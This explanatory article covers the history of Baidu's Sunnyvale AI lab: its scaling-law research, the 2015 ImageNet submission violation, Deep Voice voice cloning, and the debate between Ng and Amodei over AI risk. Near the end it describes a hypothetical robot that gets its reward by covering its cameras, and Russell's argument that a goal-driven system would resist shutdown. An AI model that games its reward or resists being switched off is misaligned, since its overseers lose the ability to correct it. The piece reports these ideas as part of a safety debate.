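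More recent work supports the other half of the claim, that the exponent depends on the task. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the simplest of which considered only the previous word. The exponents changed steadily as the language became simpler. Transformers also followed scaling laws when they learned to predict random walks on a graph, even where the data had no power-law pattern. This experiment shows that scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data, which had been a common explanation for them. The work leaves open whether a new network design could steepen the curve on a given task.

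A change that lowers the curve without making it steeper can still help a lot. With an exponent of −0.066, a 5% reduction in loss is equivalent to training on about 2.2 times as much data, because 2.2^−0.066 is roughly 0.95. In speech, where the curve is steeper, the same reduction is equivalent to only about 1.2 times as much data. In Hestness and colleagues' character models, switching to an update rule called Adam lowered the loss by about 5%, though the best networks then needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

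Jared Kaplan, who co-led the OpenAI study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His claim is compatible with Baidu's finding, because many downward shifts can together outweigh growth in data and computation without changing the slope. It is equally compatible with steeper slopes.

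### The projections of 2019

The lab's researchers used their curves to estimate what future systems would need. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) collected ambitious accuracy targets from specialists and earlier studies, then calculated how much data each target would require and how large a network would fit that data. They also estimated how long one pass through the data would take on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100, a leading GPU of the time.

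| Task | Error, then and target | Growth in data | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, words | 3.37 to 2.48 | 100 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Language, characters | 1.30 to 0.70 bits | 971 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% to 12% | 750 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% to 4% | 33 times | 727 million | 93 days |
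| Images | 19.4% to 5% | 81 times | 732 million | 84 days |

These numbers depend on the power law holding all the way to the target. That is doubtful for language, because the targets are near the estimated limit for English, where the curve should already be flattening. Reaching them could take much more than 100 times the data. The entry for speech also looks too high, because the exponent and error rates that Hestness and colleagues list imply about 20 times the data.

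The researchers also worked out how to split the word model's training among many chips. After a change to the network cut the computation more than tenfold, 2,048 chips could complete a pass through the training data in about a week, using only 14.5% of their arithmetic capacity. The researchers concluded that language would need networks of roughly 20 to 200 billion parameters, and they urged chip makers to provide more memory for recurrent networks.

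The estimate of size held up better than the advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, but it was a transformer, and by then transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language work. Researchers could use learning curves to estimate how large a network should be, but not to predict that a different kind would replace it.

### Who deserves credit for what

In March 2018 Adrian Colyer reviewed the 2017 paper in a blog post with the same title, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018). He called the paper "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategies. But most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for better architectures, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Few readers outside the field heard of Baidu's result until late 2024.

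That November, Booth (2024) wrote in TIME's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* that Baidu had demonstrated predictable gains from more data and computing power in 2017, and that OpenAI noticed the same trend in 2020 and coined the term "scaling laws". Other accounts, such as Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a reworded copy of a news story, relied on Dario Amodei's recollection of the 2014 speech work. After Anthropic listed on the stock market, Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (2026) ("Baidu's fiercest former employee") still traced the idea to Amodei's time at Baidu. However, Amodei was not an author of the 2017 paper, and noticing that larger speech networks did better is a much smaller achievement than measuring the improvement across four fields.

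The idea that error should fall as a power law of the amount of training data is older than either company's work. In 1992 Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues derived such curves mathematically, with exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2 depending on the assumptions. At Bell Labs, Corinna Cortes and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*, fitted power laws to results from small training sets and used them to predict how well a classifier would do when trained on a large one, which let them avoid fully training poor candidates. Baidu's researchers recommended much the same thing in 2017 and did not cite the Bell Labs paper.

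Hestness and colleagues cited Michele Banko and Eric Brill (2001), who trained programs to choose between easily confused words on subsets of a billion-word collection. They thought those results appeared to follow a power law, and they described their own method as similar. They estimated that the size of Banko and Brill's models grew with the amount of training data with an exponent of about 0.72, close to the 0.69 Baidu found for word-level language models.

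The lab's 2015 speech table added a measurement on a modern neural network, but only for one task and one network size. The 2017 paper was the first to show the pattern in deep learning across such different tasks, using the best network size for each amount of training data. Hestness and colleagues claimed only this, qualified with "to the best of our knowledge", and nothing in the earlier work contradicts the claim.

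A shorter paper from the lab anticipated another of OpenAI's main conclusions, that large models are more efficient to train. Soon after the 2017 study, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos wrote *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, which reported that larger networks needed fewer training steps to get close to their lowest error. They held the batch size fixed, so fewer steps meant fewer examples processed. They saw this in word, character and speech models, up to a size where the gains stopped.

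Booth's mention of computing power gives Baidu too much credit. Its researchers varied the data and looked for the size of network that suited it, and they treated computation as a cost to estimate afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss as a separate function of three quantities: the number of parameters N, the amount of data D, and the training computation C. The exponents were −0.076, −0.095 and −0.050, so ten times the computation, divided in the best way, lowers the loss by about 11%. They also found one formula for the effect of N and D together:

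L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

α_N and α_D are the sizes of the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are constants from the fit. If D is very large, the second term becomes negligible and only the size of the network matters, while only the data matters if N is very large. Increasing one without the other therefore brings less and less improvement.

The most influential addition was a rule, absent from Baidu's papers, for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best network size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the network about five times as large, use about twice as much text, and end training well before the network stops improving.

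In their section on related research, OpenAI's team cited the 2017 paper and the 2019 follow-up and called them "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They also pointed out that Baidu's results disagreed with theirs. Baidu had found that the data had to grow faster than the network, while OpenAI found that it could grow more slowly. The table shows how much more data each result implies for a network ten times as large.

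| Study | How the researchers matched data to size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | Best network for each dataset | 28 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Enough data to limit overfitting | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Best use of a computing budget | 2.3 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Best use of a computing budget | 10 times |

Part of the gap exists because the two groups asked different questions. Baidu's researchers started from a dataset and looked for the network that learned most from it. They did little to stop large networks from memorising the examples. OpenAI's researchers used a technique that limits memorising, and they treated computation as the scarce resource when budgeting.

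The last two rows do address the same question, and OpenAI's answer to it was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. One fault they identified was that OpenAI's team had not matched the schedule for lowering the learning rate to the length of each run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. To test the new rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same amount of computation on far less text.

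## Departures from the lab and its members' opposing views of AI risk

By the time the scaling study came out in December 2017, Amodei, Ng and Coates had all left Baidu. Amodei left first, after about a year in Sunnyvale. He spent ten months at Google Brain, according to Kantrowitz, and joined OpenAI in 2016. Catanzaro returned to Nvidia the same year.

### How the lab came apart

Kantrowitz attributes the lab's decline to its success. As its technology became more valuable, people within Baidu fought over who controlled it, and interference from powerful figures in China then drove researchers away. This is one journalist's account. Kantrowitz does not name the people who interfered or the witnesses, and Ng declined to comment.

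The article's timing is also doubtful. It describes the team as falling apart when Elon Musk invited Amodei to a dinner in Menlo Park with Sam Altman and others, which led to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. Deep Speech 2, DeepBench and the scaling study all came out after that dinner. The disputes may have begun in 2015, but the lab kept producing some of its best work for two more years.

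Ng announced his resignation on 22 March 2017, in a letter that praised Baidu's leaders and mentioned no dispute. Crowe (2017), in *Baidu AI Leader Andrew Ng Resigns*, reprinted the letter but wrongly placed 1,300 employees in the Sunnyvale lab. Ng's figure of 1,300 was for Baidu's whole AI Group, including 300 people in Baidu Research. The Sunnyvale lab was only part of the group.

Baidu's shares fell by nearly 3% within hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Plan for Artificial Intelligence without Andrew Ng* (2017). The former head of the Big Data Lab had recently joined Baidu's competitor Tencent, and the former head of the self-driving unit was leaving to start a company. Some outsiders concluded that Baidu could not keep its best people, which would mean the problem extended well beyond the Sunnyvale lab.

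Wang Haifeng, a specialist in language processing, took over the AI Group, and Lin Yuanqing became head of Baidu Research. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017) reported that Coates had removed the job from his LinkedIn profile and that an unnamed insider had confirmed his departure. Neither Coates nor Baidu would comment, according to TechNode (2017). In October, TechNode reported that Lin had left too.

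Baidu stayed in California. In March 2017 it announced a second Silicon Valley lab to work on self-driving cars. A Reuters report that June, published in Fortune as *Baidu Is Leading China’s Self-Driving Charge From Silicon Valley* (2017), described a technical team of 200 people there. Evangelos Simoudis, a venture investor, expected the work to shift gradually to China. In January 2018 Baidu Research added two more labs and kept the original one in Sunnyvale. It is unclear whether that lab still exists as a separate unit.

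### The ImageNet violation of 2015

Baidu's worst research scandal of these years occurred at another of its labs. ImageNet's organisers ran an annual contest in recognising photographs. Teams could submit results to a test server at most twice a week, which limited their chances of tuning a system to the test. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period.

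With that many attempts, a team can pick whichever of several similar systems happens to score best. Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8%, so even a small advantage mattered. The organisers said the result was not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months.

The submissions came from the Heterogeneous Computing team under Ren Wu. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) identifies him as a distinguished scientist at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, which SiliconANGLE places in Beijing. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* reports that Wu himself worked in California, so his team is easily confused with the Sunnyvale lab. Ng oversaw both labs.

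Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Wu, saying that he had told junior engineers to break the limit. Wu denied cheating. He told AIwire that the limit applied to individuals, so his paper's five authors could have submitted about 260 times. Even on that reading, the five could submit only ten times a week, and Wu admitted that the team had twice exceeded this, which he called a mistake. His argument also doesn't explain why five people needed 30 accounts.

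### Deep Voice and voice cloning

In 2017 the Sunnyvale lab also worked on turning text into speech. *Deep Voice* (Arik, Chrzanowski and colleagues, February 2017) kept the stages of a conventional system but used a neural network for each. One network used CTC to find the phoneme boundaries in the training recordings. The others converted spelling to phonemes, predicted each phoneme's length and pitch, and produced the sound wave. The last step was the slowest, because the network generated thousands of values for each second of audio, one after another. The lab's engineers made this step up to 400 times as fast as earlier versions, fast enough to produce speech in real time.

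Deep Voice 2, which followed in May, learned hundreds of voices from less than half an hour of speech each. It shared most of its parameters among all the speakers and gave each speaker an embedding, a short list of numbers that described the voice. Deep Voice 3 replaced most of the separate stages with a single network and trained on more than 2,000 speakers.

If a few numbers can describe a voice, a system may be able to work them out for a new speaker. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arik, Chen and colleagues, February 2018) tested two ways of doing this. One method continued training the speech network on a few recordings of the new speaker, which gave the more natural and accurate copy. The other trained a separate network to estimate the numbers, called an embedding, directly from the recordings, which was much faster and needed less memory.

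The paper presented voice cloning as a way to personalise speech software, but the same method could help a criminal impersonate someone on the telephone. The researchers measured a clone's quality partly by whether speaker-verification software accepted it as the real person, so a clone that scored better was also more useful for fraud.

### Where the scaling work went

Several of the lab's researchers continued its work on scale at other companies. Amodei and Rewon Child, who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, wrote OpenAI's January 2020 scaling paper with eight others. Later that year Heewoo Jun, who had co-written Baidu's 2017 study, co-wrote OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. That paper reported power laws, each with a constant added for the irreducible error, in models of images, video and mathematics problems.

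Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, who also co-wrote the 2017 study, worked at Google on T5 (2019), a family of text models with up to 11 billion parameters. Narang was also the second author of the paper on PaLM (2022), a model with 540 billion parameters. Joel Hestness, who led the study at Baidu, moved to the chip company Cerebras and worked on Cerebras-GPT (2023), a series of models that followed DeepMind's rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Greg Diamos, after helping to found MLPerf, co-founded Lamini, which adapted language models for businesses. He told Kantrowitz that the scaling laws were the most significant discovery he had seen in his life.

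The largest group worked with Catanzaro at Nvidia. Five of the six people who wrote *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) had worked at the lab. Catanzaro, Jared Casper and Patrick LeGresley co-wrote Deep Speech 2, Mohammad Shoeybi co-wrote Deep Voice, and Mostofa Patwary co-wrote the scaling study. Their program divided the large matrices in each layer of a network among several GPUs and used all-reduce to add up the partial results. They used 512 GPUs to train a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, far too large to train on one GPU of the time.

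### Ng's case against worrying

Ng and Amodei worked on the same speech project but came to very different views of where such systems might lead. In Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared guarding against hostile AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in hundreds of years and then die from overpopulation there, but nobody could do useful work on the problem now.

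He saw no realistic path from the software his colleagues were writing to software that would turn on people. He said computers were becoming more intelligent, but most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentience. He also thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". As evidence, he pointed to translation systems, which had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Hostile AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, he thought, and he did not know how to work on it productively so far in advance. He thought job losses were a bigger worry.

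The translation example was surprising from someone who had staked his career on scale. People do still learn from much less data than machines, but the example was a poor guide to what machines could achieve, because language models trained on even more text now translate very well. Ng could fairly reply that the transformer was one of the new ideas he had said would be necessary.

Ng told Garling in the same year that a dangerous AI might depend on some technology nobody had yet heard of, and that he could not tell what would happen even five years ahead. That uncertainty weakens his case as much as it supports it, because someone who cannot see five years ahead has little basis for ruling out a danger in twenty. When he repeated the Mars line in March 2016, he did accept that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots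 Will Take Your Job*).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered him in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Russell argued that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also rejected the comparison with Mars, because companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer parallel, he argued, would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

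Russell thought a machine could be dangerous without becoming conscious or malicious, which addresses Ng's point about sentience. In his view, a very capable system that pursued a badly specified goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had also warned against confident forecasts. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

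The asteroid comparison is less useful against Ng's claim that early work would be unproductive. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what they must move, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like. To answer Ng fully, researchers had to show that they could do useful work on existing systems.

### Amodei's path

Amodei began that work while at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) dealt with accidents, meaning harm that designers did not intend, rather than hostile machines. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster or, if rewarded for seeing no mess, cover its cameras. The other problems were how to supervise a system when checking every action is impractical, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable in conditions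 unlike its training. For each problem, the researchers proposed experiments that were feasible at the time.

At OpenAI, Amodei led the development of GPT-3, which Kantrowitz reports used 50–60% of the company's computing power. Amodei and several colleagues left in December 2020 after disputes with OpenAI's leaders and founded Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of those colleagues, told Kantrowitz that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". If it worked well enough to become as smart as a person, Clark said, "you can't help but be concerned" about safety.

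Learning curves alone don't support Clark's inference. The curves Amodei saw in Sunnyvale measured errors in transcripts, and the later ones measured how well a model predicted text. Neither shows at what point a system becomes as capable as a person. Concluding that a capable system would be dangerous requires a further argument, such as Russell's about badly specified goals. The order of events is also less simple than Clark's description suggests. Amodei was writing about safety in 2016, but he says in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that his confidence in scaling came with GPT-2 in 2019. Scaling probably made an existing concern more urgent.

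Amodei objects to being called a "doomer". His father died in 2006 of an illness that became 95% curable within four years, and Amodei says this taught him the harm of slow progress.

### Where the two views part

Ng's position has hardened since 2015. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. He said large companies were spreading fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He repeated the accusation in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter to readers of The Batch, and added that some entrepreneurs talk up the dangers of their products to attract investors. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

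Ng was responding to a wave of public resignations and warnings that began when an Anthropic researcher quit. He saw them as a campaign to influence regulation, but Constantin writes that The Next Web's reporting had found people imitating one another without coordination. Financial motives cannot explain the origin of Amodei's concern, since he was writing about AI accidents more than four years before he had a company to protect, but they could still affect which laws he favours. Ng also has a financial interest, because he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and strict rules on AI models could raise their costs.

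Their estimates of the risk are very far apart. A one-in-10-million chance of extinction over a century amounts to 800 expected deaths, given about eight billion people alive, and a government could reasonably address other dangers first. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure covers more than extinction, but if even a small part of it is extinction, the danger outweighs almost every other.

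Much of this gap comes from different expectations of scaling. Ng thought in 2015 that existing methods would fall well short of human ability however much data they had. Amodei told Midha in 2023 that models would keep improving greatly even without better algorithms. They also differ on timing. Briefly reports that in 2026 Ng thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, was decades away. Amodei has signed a statement, reproduced by Clark, saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of that work.

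Ng and Amodei are closer than their language suggests on whether people can make AI safe in advance. Amodei told Midha that theorists who worked on safety apart from the development of AI had not been very successful, which is partly what Ng had predicted. But Amodei concluded that developers should work on safety as they build, using AI systems to study and check other AI systems, and should have to show that a model is safe before moving to a more capable one. He also shares some of Ng's dislike of regulation, and warned that a system requiring 15 licences for each model would never work.

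Amodei and Ng both compare AI with aviation. Amodei cited it as a field where regulation had roughly balanced progress against safety. On a podcast in August 2026, according to a Chinese summary on NetEase, Ng said that nobody can control an aircraft perfectly but that engineers can make it safe enough, and that the same holds for AI. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the faults. The comparison therefore supports Ng's view if AI failures stay small enough to learn from. Dafoe and Russell's concern was that the failure of a system more intelligent than its designers might be irreversible, in which case engineers would have to make the system safe before it failed for the first time.
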